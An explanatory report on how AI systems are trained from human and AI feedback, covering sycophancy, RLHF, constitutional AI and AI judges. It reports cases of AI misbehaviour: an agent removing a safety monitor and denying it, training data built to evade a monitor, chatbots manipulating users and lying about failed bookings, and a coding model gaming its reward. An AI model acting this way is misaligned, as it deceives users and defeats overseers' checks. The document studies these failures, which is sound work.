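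Reward models trained only on verdicts can also fail to learn the right reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared the reasons these models listed for their judgements with the reasons people gave. Training on verdicts alone could make a model agree with people's choices more often while its reasons matched theirs less. Agreement with people's reasons fell by 4% on one dataset and by 7% on another that was unlike the training data. Training on both verdicts and reasons raised this agreement by 12% on the first dataset, but most of the improvement did not carry over to the second, where agreement rose by only 1.4%.

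### When the lesson fades

Tice and colleagues (2026) reported that documents about good behaviour reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. OpenAI had much less success when it tested their documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, March 2026).

The researchers trained one version of the model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose to behave well, and a second on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly. A third version got no extra documents. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

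On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. In a wider range of chat tests, these two models scored about the same on most measures, and the one trained on bad examples did better on one. In tests where the models carried out tasks, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

The documents explained why each AI had rejected the alternative, but these reasons did not make the lesson last. Two differences may explain why Anthropic's results were better. Many of its documents described Claude's own character, whereas OpenAI used stories about other AIs. Anthropic's later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. OpenAI calls its results preliminary and suggests that other kinds of document might work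 better.

Later training can also weaken what a finished model has learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a small amount of data, sometimes harmless data, made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. If the engineering firm fine-tuned its assistant on old project reports to teach it technical vocabulary, the firm might weaken what the assistant had learned about alarms. The game-playing programs that forgot which moves were disastrous had a similar problem. Developers would therefore need to repeat important lessons and test for them again after each round of training.

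OpenAI's revised Model Spec relies on models generalising well, but the company has not yet shown how well its new training achieves this. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and care, so that models could apply them in unfamiliar situations. The company was exploring new training methods to teach these values and planned to publish the results later, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also said that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, it had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

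OpenAI has measured how often several of its models follow the Spec. The rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some improvement was to be expected, because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The figures also combine the effects of many changes in training, so they can't show whether teaching values works better than teaching specific behaviour.

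### Harmless-looking examples can teach harm

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated monitor could catch bad lessons by reading the training data. The researchers asked Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses for its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

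The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But the result shows that examples can look acceptable and still teach something harmful. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also cite earlier work in which biographical facts made a model broadly misaligned, even though a reviewer checking them one by one would have had no reason to object.

This is a serious problem for teaching through a few careful judgements. A person can check whether each correction is right, but what the model learns from it depends on how the model combines it with everything else it has learned. Developers therefore have to test the trained model on new cases as well as check the corrections.

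### Deciding new cases by precedent

One response is to keep the judgements themselves and use them as precedents, much as common-law courts do. A panel would decide hard cases about confidences and record the facts, the decision and perhaps the reasons. In a new case, the assistant would look up the most similar past cases and follow those decisions. People who disagree about the general rule can still agree that someone should report the gas alarm. The panel could also overturn one bad decision without retraining the model, and later training wouldn't erase the records.

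The strongest criticism of this approach is that many different rules fit the same decisions. Suppose five yes-or-no facts could matter: whether anyone could get hurt, whether the speaker asked for secrecy, whether the secret concerns only the speaker, whether the law requires a report, and whether someone who can fix the problem already knows. These facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. A rule assigns "tell" or "keep quiet" to each combination, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules.

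If the panel decides 20 different combinations, 2¹² = 4,096 rules still fit all its decisions. For each of the 12 undecided combinations, half of those rules give the answer "tell" and half don't, so the precedents alone give no guidance there. Looking up the most similar case doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant still has to know which similarities matter. For example, the technician's message may look more like a request to keep a surprise party secret than like a report of a broken sprinkler.

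Reasons can greatly narrow the choice of rules. If the panel explains that only two of the five facts matter (whether anyone could get hurt and whether someone who can fix the problem already knows), there are only four combinations and 16 possible rules. Four decisions, one for each combination, are then enough to identify the panel's rule. But the panel has to be right about which facts matter, and real cases rarely reduce to five facts.

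A language model doesn't treat all 4,096 remaining rules as equally likely either. Its training text included a great deal about secrets and accidents, so it will usually favour a rule that makes sense to people. This is why a few cases can teach a model so much. But it also means that the model's existing tendencies determine how it handles whatever the cases leave open, and emergent misalignment shows that the results can surprise experts.

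The choice of cases also matters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new spec's examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If safety, the law and the speaker's own wishes all favour telling someone, the decision doesn't show which should take priority when they conflict. The case of the employee with the Friday chemotherapy appointments is a more useful precedent, because an assistant that looks for danger would treat her differently from one that looks for broken rules.

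Written principles have gaps too. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that it had used more than 300,000 test questions about conflicts between values to find thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the written specifications for AI models. Precedents can settle some of these, and principles can show how far a precedent should extend. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' view that training on both principles and examples of good behaviour works best.

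A panel could check what the assistant had learned by testing it on cases the panel had decided but not shown it. If the assistant agreed with the panel on 60 such cases, chosen at random, its error rate on cases of that kind would probably be below 5%, because an assistant with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 60 right. The test would cover only the kinds of case the panel had thought to decide.

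## What happens when the teachers misjudge, or number in the millions?

Testing an assistant against a panel's decisions shows only whether it agrees with the panel, so an assistant that shares the panel's mistakes passes the test. Collecting more human judgements, the usual response to a shortage of them, corrects only random mistakes, not those that most judges share.

Suppose several judges compare each pair of replies and the majority decides. In 90% of pairs, each judge independently picks the better reply 70% of the time. In the other 10%, the worse reply flatters the user, and each judge picks the better one only 40% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right.

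| Judges per pair | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with flattery | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 67% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 85% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 90% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Almost never | 90% |

Adding judges made almost all the labels on flattery wrong, but a developer who looked only at the last column would conclude that the extra judges were worth paying for.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

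Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user says or implies, even when it is false or unwise. It often increases during training meant to improve the model's behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace this increase to a small bias in people's preferences.

Suppose training maximises the learned reward R, with the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the original policy π₀. The ideal result is a policy that gives each reply y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

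π₀(y | x) × exp[R(x, y) / β]

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one reply against another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters prefer agreement by 55% to 45%, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time. With β = 0.05, it agrees 93% of the time, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

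More generally, Shapira and his colleagues prove that sycophancy increases exactly when the original model's agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(R/β) than its other replies. A few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can be enough. If the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, because it assigns high probability to the correct answer, training has little sycophancy to amplify.

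Strong judgements can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters compare ten equally likely agreeing replies with one correction. They prefer nine of the agreeing replies to the correction by 55% to 45%, but 95% of them prefer the correction to the tenth. On the reward model's logarithmic scale, the nine mild preferences add up to 1.8 and the strong one contributes −2.9, so agreement gets a lower average reward than the correction. The model should become less sycophantic, at least if training changes it only slightly. This gives some support for concentrating human effort on cases where careful judges would clearly reject flattery.

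The researchers also measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a mistaken hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

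As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty, 0.20 in the example above, is just large enough to stop the model from agreeing more often than it originally did. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs software that can detect when a belief is false and when a reply endorses it, and endorsements can be subtle.

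Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the reply, since someone with a mistaken belief may reward a reply for affirming it. They have not tested this, but chatbot users do rate replies to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI added such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the new version within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an example from The RLHF Book, a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

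The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. The company did not measure how much each change contributed.

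Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. Their response was weak evidence, because if users' ratings favour agreeable replies, a trial that relies on those ratings will favour an agreeable model.

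The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block its release, even when the numbers look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same update, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The episode is weak evidence for preferring a few careful judges to a crowd. The expert testers noticed something that the ratings missed, but they could not say exactly what it was, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

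### Do models learn to mislead the people who judge them?

People may also approve a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes this more likely. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program.

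Training the models led evaluators to approve more of their work, but the work was hardly more accurate. With a reward model trained on ordinary chatbot comparisons, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 47% to 70%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

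The result about stories now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model had never seen the stories. The model answering the questions had seen only the beginning of each story, which in more than 85% of cases was not enough to work out the answer. Without the information it needed to learn to answer correctly, it could raise its score only by sounding right. The original team replied that they limited the information by design, because human evaluators also have limited information.

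The critics then repeated the training with complete stories, a newer model and a prompt that made it reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little but didn't get worse. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Together, the two studies suggest that training rewards persuasion when the judge can't check the facts, and that it can reward honesty more when the judge can.

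Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied judges who can be led astray even when the facts are clear. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

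The chatbot scored about the same after training as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Mixing in conventional safety data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In another, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying about this but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

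Williams and his colleagues wrote the simulated users to be exploitable, so their experiment doesn't measure how often real users reward manipulation, but it shows why users' ratings carry a risk that paid raters' labels mostly avoid. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. It may have a great deal of information about a user, which could let it exploit that user's particular weaknesses.

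### Judging after the outcome

One possible fix is to ask people for their judgment after they have seen the outcome. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised simulated customers who couldn't see the products' full details. The researchers scored each customer's choice by its real value to the customer. A product that lacked a required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper one was also suitable.

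When the chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. It told one customer who wanted an 8K screen that two televisions had one, when none did. The researchers then had software simulate what the customer would buy and how the purchase would turn out, and show this to the judge before asking for a rating. With this change, satisfaction and real value rose together. A study with human participants also found that this training improved both.

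The simulator does not need to be perfectly accurate. Liang and colleagues point out that if its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But a simulator that left out the danger of gas would show the technician a quiet week with no alarm, and he would rate the assistant's silence highly. The score also counts only the customer's interests, so somebody would have to include the employee's loss in the outcome to protect her from an assistant that reveals her job search to her manager.

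### Learning from users every day

Users are still the most obvious source of additional feedback, because they react to an AI's behaviour all the time and don't have to be paid. Several companies have described how they update models already in use.

Meta trained models to play characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested each against the version then in use, in a week-long trial on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

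Even with millions of users, Meta took its main reward from trained annotators, because users' reactions remained noisy after extensive filtering. It used predictions of two reactions, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, only to help select examples for the model to imitate. Live use was valuable mainly as a source of up-to-date conversations. In one trial, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model increased use of the characters by 10.6% more than training on prompts from conversations with earlier versions.

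The one version that failed had been optimized too heavily for its reward model's scores. The reward model trained on users' conversations rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but the one trained on internal testers' conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. People also used it slightly less. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models' win rates, as a warning.

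The coding company Cursor updates its model, Composer, much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the software collects users' responses, then adjusts, tests and releases the model. In a trial, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

Composer also found two ways to exploit this system. The software originally discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. An assistant that asks questions may have learned to avoid penalties rather than to find out what people want. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

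Recommendation systems use similar methods. *AIGQ* (2026) describes software that suggests searches on the shopping site Taobao. Updating the software daily based on clicks raised click rates in a ten-day trial. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training a video recommender directly on users' behaviour increased viewing time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. The report also argues that direct signals are harder to exploit.

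### Satisfaction or values?

Some of these signals are better evidence than others that the AI did something worthwhile. A click shows only that a suggestion looked attractive. An edit that stays in a program has at least survived some use, so it is more like a judgment made after seeing the outcome. Meta's engagement measures rise when people enjoy a conversation, but they would also rise if people became dependent on such conversations.

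All of them also have the same weakness as learning from users' follow-up messages. They record only the reactions of the person using the system, but many values concern other people.

So deployment can supply almost unlimited feedback about whether replies are useful and pleasant, and companies have used it to make measurable improvements. It supplies much less feedback about duties to other people. Users' conversations can still help teach these duties, because they contain cases that developers would not have invented and that a careful judge could review.

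### When users disagree

Some disagreement among millions of teachers comes from carelessness, and some comes from real differences in what people want. Carelessness does little damage. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of replies to Meta's users. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one annotator's choice picked at random. The two models predicted unanimous choices about equally well, with accuracies of 70.9% and 71.0%, compared with 66.8% before training. But the test used only unanimous choices, so it can't show what happens to people who disagree for good reason.

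Ordinary training can almost completely erase a minority's preferences. Suppose 70% of the engineering firm's staff want the assistant to tell colleagues who is off sick, and 30% don't. Suppose also that raters split the same way, and that the original model is equally likely to tell or not. The reward gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β = 1, the trained assistant tells 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, it keeps the information private about once in 4,800 conversations. Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into sycophancy in the same way.

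A comparison also doesn't record how much the answer matters to each person. If telling colleagues benefits each member of the 70% majority by one point and harms each member of the 30% minority by ten, the policy produces 70 points of benefit and 300 points of harm for every 100 staff. The labels would be the same if the minority hardly cared.

Meta found that Hindi speakers were losing out in this way. Its characters often answered them in English, and the reward model was biased towards English replies. Meta collected extra comparisons to correct the bias and added examples of the failures to the policy's training. On a difficult test, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Targeted feedback worked well here, but somebody had to notice the problem first, and the right answer was one that everyone could agree on.

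Giving each user a personal model avoids averaging. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users, and promised them more control. That makes sense for tone or level of detail, but Williams and colleagues warn that a user could train a personal model to behave harmfully with that user alone, which general tests would not detect. OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse.

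Personal models can't settle conflicts between people either. If the manager's assistant learns to share everything and the employee's learns to keep secrets, the firm still has to decide whether her job search stays private. OpenAI has said it is exploring ways to gather broader, democratic feedback on ChatGPT's default behaviour. A vote would make the choice more legitimate, but the majority could still outvote the people with the most to lose.

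### Training that allows for flawed judges

In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) propose a training method that assumes raters may be wrong by a limited amount, ρ. If raters prefer reply A with probability P, the correct probability could be anything from P − ρ to P + ρ. The method trains the model for the worst case in that range, using new comparisons of the replies the model produces during training.

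They show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

ρβ × the average of |h|

Here h measures how far training has shifted the policy from the original towards one of two replies. For a single pair considered alone, the method in effect moves each preference towards 50% by ρ. If ρ is 0.05, the policy learns from a 70% preference as if it were 65%, and a 55% preference has no effect. That would have prevented sycophancy from growing in the earlier example. The researchers also prove that their method settles in a reasonable number of steps, though only for simplified policies that choose from a limited list of replies.

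Unlike a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, this approach doesn't require anyone to know which way the judges are biased. But it discounts good judgements as much as bad ones. If raters prefer flattery by 70% to 30%, ρ has to be 0.2 to cancel the bias. The policy would then also learn nothing from judges who are right about difficult secrets 60% of the time, however many there are.

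## How far can AI take over the human teacher's work?

If ordinary raters are hurried and like flattery, a developer might do better to ask people for much less feedback. People would write down the principles they want an assistant to follow, or carefully judge a small sample of its replies. An AI model would then judge the remaining replies by applying those principles or imitating those judgements. This method, which researchers call AI feedback, is the strongest alternative to collecting more human feedback, because developers can add AI judges as easily as they generate more replies.

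### Sixteen principles in place of thousands of labels

The method began at Anthropic with Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that would turn down harmful requests, and they wanted to train it without any human labels saying which replies were harmful. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and wrote 16 short principles. Training then went as follows:

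1. The helpful model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The software picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer in the light of it.
3. The model rewrites the answer to fix the problem. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
4. A fresh pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
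5. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate AI judge reads them with a randomly chosen principle and gives the probability that each is the better one.
6. A reward model trains on these probabilities, and reinforcement learning proceeds as in RLHF.

The judge made 182,831 comparisons about harm. People still contributed data, including 42,496 of the harmful prompts and 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, which helped train the same reward model.

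Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and about as helpful. It also explained its objections, while the older assistant often gave evasive replies like "I can't answer that". But the comparison partly reflects a change of instructions. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked for the more harmless reply, which favoured evasion. In the final tests, it told crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained the objection. A developer using AI feedback can make such a change by rewriting a principle and generating new labels, without hiring people for another round.

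The AI judge had its own faults. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and told users they were "valued, and cared for". When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it gave nearly all its choices a probability close to 100%, so the researchers restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which improved the assistant's behaviour. Bai and colleagues also point out that the principles contain very little information and so deserve careful study. Unlike a careless click, which affects one label, a badly worded principle can affect thousands.

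### What developers say they do now

Anthropic says Claude uses its constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that this material helps train later versions of Claude.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how people write the rules for the company's models. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the result. OpenAI expects to need such rules even for much more capable models, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. It also uses deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written policies before they answer, but calls this an incomplete solution.

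*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's judgements still help train and test AI raters at Google DeepMind. So people decide what the AI should value at all three companies, and AI models do some of the judging at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of these accounts gives the share of labels that still comes from people.

### What the same money buys

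AI labels are far cheaper than human ones. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a human comparison costs about $1.30. An AI comparison cost one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries, even though a model also had to write the conversation and both answers. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 helpfulness comparisons from humans or about 98,000 from AI.

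The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters separately on AI data and human data. On helpfulness, AI data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. One model's win rate against a set of reference answers fell from 88% to 79% when the budget reached $1,000. Human data had little effect at these budgets, but with $13,000 of it, or 10,000 comparisons, two of the three models did better than they had with any amount of AI data. On summaries, human data never matched AI data. A Llama model's win rate was 59% after training on $13,000 of human data and 72% after training on AI data that cost at most $1,000.

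These results don't isolate the effect of the judgements' quality, because the human and AI datasets also contained different prompts and answers. The AI judge that scored the trained models may have favoured those trained on AI data. On the other hand, $1.30 is probably too low a price for the best human dataset, HelpSteer3, in which at least three people judged each pair. The source of the human data also mattered a great deal. When the researchers used comparisons inferred from Reddit votes, all three models ended up worse than before training.

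To check the AI judge that scored the models, two of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers for each task themselves.

| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| The AI judge and the first person | 72% | 78% |
| The AI judge and the second person | 76% | 66% |

On these small samples, the judge agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with each other. But overall agreement can hide a serious weakness. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a person and an AI system sorted 105 chatbot responses by how they dealt with a request, and agreed on 68.6%. Of the 74 responses that the person classed as complying, refusing or asking for clarification, the AI put 67 (91%) in the same class. It agreed on only 5 of the 27 that the person classed as "safe help", and on none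 of the four classed as "source isolation". If those two classes had made up only one response in a thousand, overall agreement would have been about 90%, and the problem would have been easy to miss. Only one person sorted the responses, so some of the disagreements may have been due to her mistakes.

### When the judge shares the pupil's blind spots

An AI judge helps most when it makes different mistakes from the model it is training. Suppose an assistant gives a bad reply in 1% of conversations. If the judge misses a tenth of these at random, it approves one bad reply per 1,000 conversations. If the judge learned from much the same text as the assistant, and misses 90% of the bad replies because it has the same gaps, such as not recognizing why a disconnected gas alarm matters, it approves nine per 1,000.

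Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve this. The AI that labelled the training data for Banerjee and colleagues judged every pair 32 times, and 92% of its helpfulness votes matched the majority. Repetition removes random mistakes but not consistent ones, such as those of a thousand raters who all like flattery. The reward models that preferred replies endorsing a user's false belief were also AI judges, and training a policy against them can give it the same fault.

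Checking one AI judge against another has a similar weakness. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared a smaller judge with a larger model from the same family, which stood in for human judgement. They agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. The researchers read the 28 disagreements and found that the smaller judge was wrong in 15 and the larger one in 13. This check couldn't reveal mistakes that both models made. That risk was fairly small because the judges only had to compare each answer with a known correct one, which nobody has for confidences.

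### Making one person's judgement go further

AI can also help a person judge without replacing her. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built software that does this for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. It divides the task into a tree, with branches such as core functions and design, and smaller decisions under each. At each decision, the user picks or ranks a few options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The software then summarises the user's preferences so far and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, a language model writes the full specification.

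The researchers tested this on 37 specifications based on real websites. An AI model played a user who wanted one of these sites but began with a vague request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The table shows the share of the user's requirements that the finished document met, according to an AI judge.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Tree of choices |
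|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline result, a 54% improvement, is Gemini's rise from 35.9% with ordinary conversation to 55.4%. But ordinary conversation had made Gemini's documents worse than no conversation, so the improvement over no conversation is smaller, at 19%. Only one real person, a hired non-expert, tried the system. She worked through ten cases, and the documents improved as she answered more questions.

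Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask fewer questions that drew a "don't care". This raised its average score only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Also rewarding it for documents that matched the target raised the score to 55.9%. Learning from "don't care" could be dangerous when users don't know what matters. A manager setting up the office assistant might answer "don't care" to a question about disconnected safety devices, and the model would learn to stop asking about them. The researchers warn that their system can amplify an early misunderstanding and say it is not meant for safety-critical work.

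Other questions are too broad for any one expert. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask each expert only about their own field. For a diagnosis with four options, the software picks one at random and sends it to the relevant specialist, who says whether it is correct. A heart specialist might say that the patient does not have a heart disease, without knowing the correct diagnosis.

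These answers are enough to estimate how often an AI is right. Suppose an AI gives one of K options, and q is the share of cases in which it avoids the option that an expert has ruled out. A wrong answer coincides with the ruled-out option only once in K − 1 times, so the AI's accuracy is

A = 1 − (K − 1)(1 − q)

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out one 95% of the time is right 85% of the time. This estimate is less precise than one based on the same number of full answers. Matching the precision of *n* full answers takes n × [1 + (K − 2)/A] partial answers that each rule out one option, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right only 20% of the time.

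Combining full and partial answers gave an estimated accuracy of 69.7% for an AI on medical abstracts, with a smaller margin of error than the 70.4% estimate from full answers alone. The researchers also used partial answers to guide software that designs AI agents automatically, and the resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. No real experts took part, because the researchers generated the partial answers from known correct ones.

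The basic idea fits the office assistant well. A gas engineer could rule out silence about the alarm, and an employment lawyer could rule out telling the manager about a job search, even if neither knew the best reply. But the formula assumes that exactly one option is correct, while several replies to the technician might be acceptable.

Better interfaces can also help. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes one that splits two long answers into separate claims and draws lines between similar ones, so a rater can quickly see where the answers differ. A language model extracts the claims, so the rater may overlook anything the model leaves out.

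### Could an AI predict our judgement instead of asking?

Jain and colleagues argue that people must stay involved however good AI judges become, because human values keep changing and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them. They also argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. For example, if the staff of the engineering firm agree on stricter discretion after a leak, an AI can't learn of their decision by reading about other firms.

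One reply is that a person's answer may not reflect her values. A rater with two minutes per conversation may answer differently the next day, or after talking to a gas engineer. If developers want her considered judgement, her quick answer is only evidence of it. A capable model that has read thousands of arguments about secrecy might predict that judgement better than she does at the end of a shift.

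Some evidence suggests that people's quick answers are unreliable. The ten people who judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, often changed their minds. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers don't report how often their raters agreed. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, an AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But the raters improved with practice, and the same pool later reached 82.7%.

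The evidence that AI can predict people's preferences is weaker. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model saw some of a person's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the rest with 61.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This was too low, according to the paper, to replace human evaluation. Even after reading hour-long interviews with individuals, GPT-5 predicted their answers to dilemmas no better than always choosing the most popular answer would. Models may be much better at predicting what most people would conclude after careful thought. Researchers could test this directly by having a panel discuss hard cases for several days, then comparing the panel's verdicts with a model's predictions and with hurried raters' answers, but none of these studies did so.

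Even an excellent predictor of human answers would need some real ones, because the only way to check that its predictions were still right would be to ask people from time to time. People may also want to make certain decisions themselves, even predictable ones.

### Who checks the AI judge?

If an AI judges the assistant, somebody has to check the AI judge. Another AI given this job would need checking too, so the checking has to end with people. Whether AI feedback saves human work then depends on how many judgements people must still make.

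For common cases, a random sample of a few thousand conversations is enough, because the sample size needed hardly depends on how much the AI does. Rare cases are harder to check. Suppose an AI judge is right 99% of the time in general but only half the time about disabled safety devices, which come up in one conversation in a million. Its overall accuracy is still 98.99995%, and a random sample of 2,500 conversations will almost certainly contain no such case.

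One solution is to let AI judge the common cases and people judge the unusual ones. Jain and colleagues tested a version of this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI checked the facts in each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict. People decided the 280 sentences for which confidence was 62% or lower. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

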